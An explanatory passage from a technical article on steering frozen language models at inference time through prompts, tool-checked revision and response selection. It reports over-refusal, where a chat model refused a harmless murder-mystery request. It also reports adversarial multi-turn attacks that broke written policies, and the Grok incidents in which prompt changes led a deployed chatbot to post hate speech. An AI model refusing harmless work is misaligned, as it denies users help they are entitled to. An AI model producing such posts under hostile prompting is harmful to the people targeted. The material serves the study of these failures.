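# Aligning language models at inference time: prompting, tool-checked revision and response search

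## What can be steered without retraining a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It also depends on the text it is given, any feedback it receives on a draft, and the procedure that picks which of its possible responses to show the user. Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend, such as by following an instruction exactly or declining to make up a citation. Most alignment methods change the weights. Inference-time alignment keeps the weights fixed, which makes the model "frozen", and instead changes the input text, the feedback or the selection procedure while the model is in use. Engineers call running a trained model "inference".

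Many people cannot change a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can retrain a model whose weights are public, but customers of a closed model depend on its vendor to let them. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on a customer's own examples, to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

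### Responses as a probability distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every step the network computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. Software then draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens, each conditional on what came before it, gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x:

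π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

A language model gives each possible response a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, so a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of inference-time algorithms, describes generation algorithms as either sampling from this distribution or searching for an output that maximises some score. The same prompt can produce a good response on one draw and a bad one on the next, so steering a model means either making good responses more probable or selecting them after they are generated.

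### How training shifts the distribution

A base model has learned only to predict text, so when given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as a quiz page would. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, observed that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training, which is any training after text prediction, usually aims to teach the model to do the latter.

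The simplest form of retraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Other responses become less probable, since probabilities sum to one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts in this way.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, then used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x,y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired choices, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The reward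 is a rough proxy for the true quality of a response, which nobody can observe directly. When the team trained reward models on some contractors' rankings and tested them on others', the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors whose rankings they were trained on. The contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

In the last stage, PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. That would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because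 the model would lose the variety and usable uncertainty of the original distribution.

### One objective for training and for search

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity that RLHF maximises, averaged over prompts, as

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the new distribution π. The reference model, π_ref, is the frozen model that serves as the starting point. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it:

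KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The sum runs over all responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat in units of reward. The best possible π has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β = 1.

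| Response | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

The products in the fourth column sum to Z = 2.154, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.064 with a penalty of 0.297 nats, for a net value of 0.767. Leaving the model unchanged gives a net value of 0.5. Always returning C gives the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log 10, or 2.303 nats, for a net value of −0.303. So B is the most probable response, although C has the highest reward. Halving β to 0.5 reduces the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the probabilities become 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

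*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that no other distribution does better than π*. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

Because the formula multiplies a response's probability under π_ref by a term that depends on its reward, a response with probability zero keeps probability zero whatever its reward. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. A response with probability one in a billion needs a reward about 21β higher than that of a near-certain response to become as likely, and sampling it once from π_ref takes a billion draws on average. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes this dependence on what the original model can already generate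 as a fundamental limitation of sampling methods. The probability that π_ref gives to good responses is usually called coverage, and it matters a great deal for methods that sample many responses.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to remove the separate reward model from training. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), solves the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

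Z(x) takes a lot of computation to estimate, but it cancels out in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. In the example, the reward gap between C and A is log(0.343/0.1) − log(0.279/0.6), or about 2. DPO computes this difference from the model being trained, puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model to fit human comparisons. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO. DPO still changes the model's weights, as SFT and RLHF do.

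Korbak and colleagues point out that training can search for weights that approximate π*, the target distribution over responses, or a sampling procedure can draw from π* without changing the model. Their simplest case is a chatbot that must never curse. Software discards any response that contains a curse word and samples again. Suppose the model can give responses A, B and C, only A contains a curse word, and B is three times as likely as C. Discarding A raises the probabilities of B and C to 0.75 and 0.25. Separating the target from the method also distinguishes two kinds of failure, and fixing one does not fix the other. The reward can describe the wrong behaviour, or the procedure can approximate the right target badly.

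### Three levers on a frozen model

With the weights fixed, someone can still change the prompt, the information the model receives about a draft, or the rule that selects among candidates. A new prompt replaces x. Feedback extends x, so the model samples its next response conditional on the original prompt, its first draft and feedback such as the error message from a failed test. A selection rule leaves x as it was and changes which sample the system returns.

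Selecting among sampled responses cannot yield one that has zero probability under π_ref(·|x), but a new prompt or feedback changes the conditional distribution and can make a nearly impossible response likely. For example, if a model's training ended last year, sampling a thousand answers is a poor way to find out who won yesterday's election. With a news report of the result in the prompt, the model can answer correctly in one call.

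Prompts alone can shift behaviour a good deal. As a baseline for the InstructGPT models trained by Ouyang and colleagues, two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for a prompt that would make the original GPT-3 follow instructions. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3 without a such prompt in 85% of comparisons, and to those of GPT-3 with the best prompt they found in 71%. Two hours of work on prompts therefore closed part of the gap. These are 2022 results on one model family, so the ordering is more informative than the percentages.

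A selection rule ranks or rejects candidates using a reward model, which gives a learned estimate of quality, or a verifier, which checks a response against something outside the model, such as a test suite, a search result or a word count. Selection can also happen token by token, before a response is complete. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, which adds w·r to the log-probability of each candidate next token, where r scores the partial response, and renormalises. The next token's probability is then proportional to π_ref·exp(w·r), the same form as the solution above with w in place of 1/β.

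Some researchers define learning to include more than changes to a model's weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that change a model's state during deployment from methods that use more computation for search, verification or tools. State includes prompts and stored memories as well as the weights of small trainable add-ons to the network. Under this definition, a system that rewrites its own prompt after every mistake is learning, even though its model's weights stay fixed.

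### What access each lever needs

| What changes | Example | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Add an instruction or worked examples | Text in and text out |
| Feedback on a draft | Return the error from a failed test | Text in and text out, plus a tool that checks the draft |
| Choice among whole responses | Keep the best of 16 | Repeated sampling, plus a reward model or verifier |
| Choice of each token | Add a reward to each token's score | Token probabilities and control of the next token, plus a scorer for partial responses |

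*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) formally defines inference-time alignment as producing a response of high true quality from sampled responses, their reward-model scores and their log-probabilities. Best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N samples, uses only the samples and scores. Some more elaborate methods also use the log-probabilities, which commercial services increasingly withhold.

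According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom values for temperature and top_p, two settings that control how random the sampling is. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude models. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities without raising an error, and it returns exactly one response per request, so best-of-16 takes 16 requests. Anthropic offers it mainly for testing and recommends its own interface for the full set of features. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service. A forum user, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the newer models returned none, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still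 did. This is one user's test, but it takes five minutes to repeat and is worth repeating before designing anything around token probabilities. A builder who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read the token probabilities directly.

### What to settle before choosing a method

"Better aligned" is too vague a goal to build for. In *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) sort the goals in the literature into doing the task as instructed, responding in the way people prefer, and conforming to stated principles about what is good or bad. A response can meet one of these goals and fail another. Ouyang and colleagues faced such a conflict when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They had contractors prioritise helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. If a builder does not decide which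 goal takes priority, the reward model or the prompt will determine it by default.

A steering method has to be tested on cases that were not used to tune it. Trying twenty prompts and keeping the best is a form of fitting, even when the model is frozen. The InstructGPT team chose its GPT-3 prompt by reward-model score on a validation set, then compared models on a separate test set drawn from customers who were absent from the training data. Splitting by customer matters because one customer's requests tend to resemble each other. Similarly, a reward model that selects the responses cannot also grade them, because selection raises their scores whether or not the responses improve.

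The choice of method probably depends most on whether a verifier exists. Tests can check code, a proof checker can check a formal proof, and a word count can show whether a response meets a length limit. With such a check, a system can reject bad candidates with some confidence or send the error back to the model for revision. No comparable check exists for the tact of a condolence letter, so the system has to rely on a reward model or a person's judgement. If it searches long enough against a reward model, it will find bad responses that the reward model scores highly.

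Each extra candidate costs money but adds little delay, because independent candidates can run in parallel. Rounds of revision take longer because each must wait for the one before. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, ignoring cache discounts and any hidden reasoning tokens, one answer from Sol costs 0.7 cents and sixteen cost 11.2 cents. Sixteen answers from Luna cost 0.56 cents, less than one from Sol, not counting the cost of scoring them.

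## Writing instructions and examples into the prompt

Developers usually try to steer a model through its prompt before they try anything else. Chat services provide a system prompt for standing instructions. It comes before the user's request, and the user normally never sees it. Developers can also put example requests and answers there. Given a few of these, a model tends to answer the next request in the same manner, even though its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, or in-context alignment when instructions and examples alone get a base model to behave as an assistant.

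### Building and testing a prompt

A prompt writer starts with rules that a tester can check, such as "Answer in at most 120 words and name the policy you relied on" rather than "be concise and trustworthy". The writer then adds a few example requests with answers in the wanted style, including one request that the assistant should decline. A prompt can also tell the model to criticise its own draft, but this starts a revision loop, which has its own problems.

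The developer then fixes the decoding settings, where the vendor allows it. The software divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.5 makes them 0.9 and 0.1, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable token. With top-p set to 0.9, the software samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A fair comparison of two prompts requires the same settings for both, because the settings alone can change response quality considerably.

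The test set needs enough unseen requests to tell two prompts apart. If a prompt passes 80 of 100 requests, the standard error of its pass rate is 4 percentage points, so another prompt that passes 84 may be no better.

Finally, the developer removes ingredients to see which ones matter. Removing only one at a time can be misleading, because another ingredient may make up for the loss. With three ingredients, it is worth testing all eight combinations, which takes 800 responses for 100 requests.

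### What post-training changes, token by token

The more a base model differs from a post-trained one, the more a prompt has to change its output. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured this difference between Meta's Llama-2-7b and its post-trained version, Llama-2-7b-chat. They had the chat model respond to 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the response so far, then checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

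The tokens outside the top three were often matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "Remember". Words that carried the facts usually ranked first for both models. The two models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on. Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023 after fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a model gains its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text, and post-training mainly teaches it which style to use with users.

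The measurement is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. At every position, the base model was continuing text that the post-trained model had written. A base model can continue fluently from "Thank you for asking! The" to the right answer, but it would seldom write that opening itself. Counting tokens also gives "However" the same weight as "cannot", although "cannot" may turn an answer into a refusal. A token outside the base model's top three has a probability of at most 25%, so the 15 or so such tokens in a 200-token response have a combined probability of less than one in a billion, even though the post-trained model ranks each of them first. Post-training can therefore change few token choices and still make a response far more likely. The calculation does not show how rarely a base model answers well, because other wordings might be just as good.

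### URIAL's fixed prompt

If a base model mostly lacks the right opening and style, a prompt might supply both. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"). It first introduces a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, with a heading to mark each query and each answer. It then gives rules that call for helpful, honest, well-structured and engaging answers without harmful or false content, and that allow the assistant to decline controversial topics.

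Three examples follow. In the first, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines with some sympathy and suggests going to the authorities. In the other two, users ask how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights and what the common types of renewable energy are. The answers to these two open with a greeting, give a numbered list and end with a short summary and an offer of more help. Lin and colleagues chose this style because ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered that way and people seemed to like it. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and never changes, so a server can process it once and reuse the result for every request.

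The test of URIAL used 1,000 requests from existing datasets. GPT-4 scored the responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the responses to 200 harmful ones for safety. With only a template marking query and answer, Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90. Three plainly written examples raised that to 3.18, examples retrieved from a store of 800,000 for their similarity to each request raised it to 3.72, and URIAL raised it to 4.33. Llama-2-7b was the weakest base model, and its chat version still scored higher, at 4.47. The stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their trained versions did. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 against 4.44 for its fine-tuned version, and Llama-2-70b scored 4.74 against 4.67 for its chat version.

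These scores are probably a little too high for URIAL, because its examples imitate the style of GPT-4, which also judged the responses. People also compared pairs of responses to 100 of the requests. For Mistral-7B, they preferred URIAL in 20.0% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 8.9%, and called the other 71.1% a tie, so the two were about equal for single requests of this kind. Lin and colleagues did not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training, and named coding, mathematics and interactive agents as areas where a model may still need training.

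### URIAL on a standard test

Only 8% of those requests came from MT-Bench, a widely used test of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in which GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran all of MT-Bench on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI does not sell.

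| Model | First question, URIAL | First question, post-trained | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than the post-trained model on the first question only for the two models in the top rows, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It scored lower for every newer model, and on follow-up questions it scored lower for all of them, by almost four points for GPT-4. Its examples all end after one answer, which may explain part of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues extended each example to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The score reached 6.71 when they kept the original single-turn examples and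 added three two-turn ones from another dataset under a separate heading, but this was still a point below the post-trained model.

They then looked for what had made URIAL work and found that the decoding settings mattered more than anyone had reported. With a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. At other settings the bare base model did much worse, while the post-trained model's scores hardly changed. A developer who compares a prompted base model with a bare one at a temperature of 1 will therefore credit the prompt with some improvement that better settings could have produced.

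The rules made no clear difference on this test, while each added example raised the first-question score. Zhao and colleagues also altered the examples. Moving every answer to the wrong question lowered Mistral's score from 6.99 to 5.04, and using answers to questions from another category, such as a poem after a coding question, lowered it to 4.13. Both scores are below the 6.52 that Mistral got with no examples. Deleting the questions and keeping the answers gave 6.94, almost as good as the intact prompt, so the model seems to take its style from the answers.

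Zhao and colleagues added random examples from SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 high-quality requests and answers, until they filled each model's context window, at about 50 examples for Mistral and more than 200 for Llama-3.1-8B. First-question scores stopped rising at between 10 and 30 examples, while follow-up scores fell below those of the bare base model. Choosing examples carefully worked better. They tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 6.95 to 7.61 with the fourth example and to 7.81 with all three additions.

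That search picked examples by their effect on MT-Bench scores, and the reported gain is also on MT-Bench, so some of it comes from overfitting to the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which the search did not use, adding the first example raised Llama's win rate from 7.28% to 8.61% but lowered Mistral's from 8.22% to 7.53%.

Comparing prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples is fairer than comparing it with a vendor's post-trained model, which has had far more data. On first questions, Mistral did equally well whether Zhao and colleagues put up to 50 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned on them. Llama-3.1-8B did better with 3 to 30 examples in the prompt than when fine-tuned on them, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more examples to catch up. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning worked better for both models, even though its training examples were also single-turn. Someone who has twenty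 good examples and needs to answer only single questions therefore loses little by prompting instead of fine-tuning.

### Rules, examples and format

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) divided URIAL's prompt into three parts: the format (the markers around queries and answers), the rules and the examples. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on the Llama-2 base models. The models answered 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and the table gives the averages.

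| Prompt contains | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Format, rules and examples | 4.19 | 4.83 |
| Format and examples | 4.30 | 4.79 |
| Rules and examples | 4.34 | 4.77 |
| Examples only | 4.28 | 4.73 |
| Format and rules | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Format only | 2.60 | 2.98 |
| Rules only | 3.10 | 1.74 |
| Nothing | 1.91 | 2.12 |

Every prompt with examples beat every prompt without them, even across model sizes. With examples, the rules and format added almost nothing to the average. Without examples, the rules mattered a good deal, though on the 70B model only in combination with the format. Given rules alone, that model wrote responses less than a tenth as long as it did with no prompt. Tests that remove one component at a time can miss this kind of interaction.

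Huang and colleagues also ran IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as a required length. With URIAL, the responses looked like an assistant's but often failed to follow the instructions. The 70B base model averaged 30.9% on its own and 31.1% with URIAL, against 45.5% for the chat version. On the 7B model, URIAL lowered the score from 26.5% to 20.6%.

The same test bears on the superficial alignment hypothesis. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B model on the 1,000 examples from which Zhou and colleagues had derived the hypothesis, and it scored 31.0%, no better than with the prompt. Fine-tuning on 56,000 GPT-4 answers raised the score to 43.5%. On a test of factual questions, however, the base model did best without a prompt, getting 42.2% right, compared with 34.3% with the prompt and 29.4% for the chat version. The hypothesis therefore holds up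 fairly well for knowledge and tone, but it looks wrong for following exact instructions or keeping track of a conversation, because those abilities came with much more training than a change of style would need.

All of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current models. Testing style separately from compliance is still good practice.

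### How well trained models follow their prompts

Most developers now write prompts for models already post-trained to follow instructions. Rules can have more effect on these models. *One Battle After Another* (2025) measured instruction following over many turns, with and without a system prompt describing the task. Without the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's robustness score fell from 61.49 to 52.22 and its endurance fell by nearly five turns. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost three points, while Llama 4 did slightly better. A system prompt that helps one model may therefore not help its replacement, so it needs retesting when the model changes.

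Models tend to follow instructions less well as a conversation grows. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found this decline in simulated long conversations that used constraints extracted from real ones. The decline was steeper when several constraints applied at once, with accuracy falling by more than 40%. Testing a prompt only on opening requests will miss this, so a better test runs whole conversations and scores compliance at, say, the first, fifth and twentieth turns.

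Forgetting does not fully explain why models drift from their instructions. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested models under fixed constraints as they developed ideas over several turns, and describes models that could restate a constraint on demand but still broke it. Asking a model to repeat its rules is therefore a poor check on whether it obeys them. Drift does not always keep growing. When the models were pressed to elaborate, adherence levelled off after the second turn, and earlier work cited in the paper also found that drift settled at a stable level.

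Models break written rules more often when a user argues against them than when a conversation is simply long. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) gave six models custom written policies and measured how many prohibited behaviours a tester could elicit. Single requests elicited fewer than 4% of the behaviours from any model. Simple multi-turn conversations were hardly more effective, except on the smallest Llama model. But when a second language model planned the conversation as an attack and could try five strategies for each behaviour, success rates ranged from 25% for GPT-4o to 84% for Qwen3-8B.

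These are older models, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves. A written policy that holds against ordinary users can still fail against a determined one. OpenAI had trained its models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's, and GPT-4o had the best result, so resistance to attack depends partly on training. But this training did not guarantee resistance, since GPT-4o mini, at 37.6%, did barely better than Llama-3.3-70B, at 38.0%.

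### Grok's prompt in May and July 2025

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how much a prompt can change a deployed model. Its chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said someone changed the reply bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. When one user asked how many times the broadcaster HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and went straight on to South Africa, according to JusticeInfo's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts*.

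When Nolan and Smith (2025) reported on the posts for Fortune in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, they received a reply from Grok stating that xAI had given it an instruction that conflicted with its design. A model can repeat what is in its prompt, but it can also make up an explanation, so such a reply needs checking against the logs. xAI confirmed that the directive existed but denied approving it. The company reversed the change and said that whoever made it had bypassed the code review for prompts. It promised extra checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

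In July the trouble came from ordinary-looking instructions. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks about a Jewish-sounding surname, in posts that CBS News quotes and xAI deleted. According to xAI, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added outdated instructions to the bot's input. They stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI took the bot offline.

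xAI says it found the responsible lines by removing parts of the instructions and testing again, much as Huang and colleagues had done with URIAL. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces the result. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings it found in a thread, including hate speech. Matching a user's tone is a harmless request in most conversations. Under an extremist post it amounts to an instruction to write another one.

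The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company responsible and includes no measurements. It also differs from what the press first reported. NPR, in a story carried by The Public's Radio, blamed an instruction that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI had added it over the preceding weekend and removed it on 8 July. That instruction is not among the ones xAI later named, but it may have contributed along with them.

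xAI also insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is true in the sense that changing the prompt stopped the posts. Yet a prompt can only bring out what the weights make possible, and Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that toxic output was no surprise from models that start out on unfiltered online data.

xAI removed the outdated code and replaced the prompt. A week after the posts, Willison (2025) described two more faults, this time in the newly released Grok 4, in a second entry. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a viral meme about it calling itself "MechaHitler". It also sometimes searched for the views of Musk or xAI when asked what it thought about a topic. xAI changed the prompt again, telling the model to rely on its own analysis.

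Prompts can be fixed or broken quickly. By July xAI was already publishing its prompts, but other code added the harmful lines, so reviewing the prompt file alone might not have caught them. Logging and testing the complete text that reaches the model is safer, with hostile posts among the test inputs. Small wording changes also need testing. If rephrasing a rule without changing its meaning shifts the test results by more than chance would, the prompt is fragile and the next edit may break it.

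### Rules that make a model refuse too much

Stricter wording can also reduce helpfulness. In the Llama-2 experiments, URIAL's rules made the smaller models safer but slightly less helpful. For the 7B model, adding the rules to a prompt with examples and no format raised the safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered helpfulness from 4.36 to 4.25. The 70B model showed no such trade-off. An average helpfulness score doesn't show whether a drop comes from refusals or from less helpful answers.

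Training can cause over-refusal too. When Lin and colleagues asked Llama-2-70b-chat for a twist in a murder mystery, it refused, saying it couldn't promote harmful activities, and suggested a scavenger hunt instead. The base model with URIAL offered ten twists. To detect over-refusal, developers need a test set that includes both harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and requests that the assistant should decline. They then count refusals in each group separately, because a prompt that makes the model refuse every harmful request may also make it refuse harmless ones.

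## Checking and revising an answer with tools

Even with a well-tested prompt, a model gets some answers wrong. A system can catch some of these errors by checking each draft with an outside tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and giving the model the result. The model then rewrites the draft, and the system repeats the process until a draft passes or it reaches a set limit. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that needs no training and works with any model that takes in text and produces text.

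### The CRITIC loop, step by step

In the CRITIC procedure below, x is the user's question, ℘ is a fixed prompt, ŷᵢ is the i-th draft and cᵢ is the critique of that draft.

1. The model writes a first draft, ŷ₀, from ℘ and x.
2. The model examines the draft with a tool. It writes a query, software runs the tool and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes with further queries. The queries, results and comments together make up the critique cᵢ.
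3. If the critique concludes that the draft is correct, the system returns the draft and stops.
4. Otherwise, the model writes a new draft, ŷᵢ₊₁, from ℘, x, ŷᵢ and cᵢ.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 up to n times, then returns ŷₙ.

The same frozen model drafts, critiques and revises the answer. It learns the format from a few handwritten examples in the prompt, where each critique follows the line "What's the problem with the above answer?" The tool supplies evidence, but the model picks the queries, interprets the results and decides whether the draft passes, so it can misread a good search result. The procedure also has a small gap, since the user gets an unchecked answer, ŷₙ, if the budget runs out.

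### From draft to corrected answer

In one example from Gou and colleagues, a model was asked who heads the fire and rescue service in the English county of Hertfordshire. It first answered Darryl Keen. Its critique began by judging the answer plausible because the question asks for a name and the answer is one. The model then searched for the question and got a Wikipedia extract that contained no names. Next it searched for its draft answer and found a biography of Keen that listed him in the post until July 2021. The model wrongly called this consistent with its draft, but then looked for a successor and found that Alex Woodman had taken over in September 2021. Its revised answer gave both names with their dates.

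This correction scored poorly because the benchmark's stored answer was still Darryl Keen. Exact match, which requires the same answer as the reference, was zero. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Two of the revision's ten words appeared in the reference, for a precision of 0.2, and both words of the reference appeared in the revision, for a recall of 1. F1 combines these as 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1), or 0.33.

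Scores can also rise without any real correction. The model was asked which writer of the film *Evolution* had co-written a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. It changed its answer from David Diamond to David Weissman, which matched the reference, although the search results credited both men with both films. Revision can also make a correct answer wrong. In one case, the model answered that the Tennessee Volunteers football team plays in a conference based in Birmingham, Alabama, and the search confirmed this. The model then misread the question during its critique and changed the answer to Knoxville, where the university is.

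### Question answering with web search

Gou and colleagues tested CRITIC on 500 questions each from AmbigNQ (questions with several acceptable answers), TriviaQA and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts). The first draft came from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. The tool ran a Google search, opened the top result and extracted up to 400 characters. The model could correct its answer up to three times, but the process stopped early if two corrections in a row left the answer unchanged. The table gives F1 for the early 2023 version of ChatGPT.

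| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 64.3 | 79.2 | 42.8 |
| Vote among 10 sampled answers | 65.4 | 81.3 | 47.0 |
| Searching while answering (ReAct) | 64.8 | 69.8 | 50.2 |
| CRITIC without search | 67.3 | 79.9 | 46.1 |
| CRITIC with search | 74.9 | 81.7 | 52.9 |

CRITIC gained an average of 7.7 points over the first draft. The average gain fell to 2.3 points without search, when the model received the same prompt but wrote its own "evidence". On text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, CRITIC gained 5.6 points with search and none without it. Search mattered less on TriviaQA, where ChatGPT already answered most questions correctly and a simple vote did about as well as CRITIC.

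ReAct, which searches as it works towards an answer, scored almost ten points below the first draft on TriviaQA, so access to a search engine is evidently not enough to improve the answers. The model seems to do better when it first answers from memory and then searches for evidence about that answer.

Gou and colleagues also read a sample of 100 HotpotQA cases and classified the errors. Invented or misread facts made up 36% of the errors in the first drafts but only 7% of those left after CRITIC. Another 10% of the remaining errors were correct drafts that CRITIC had made wrong. Nearly half were counted as errors only because the reference answer was ambiguous, wrong or out of date.

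### Maths programs with an interpreter

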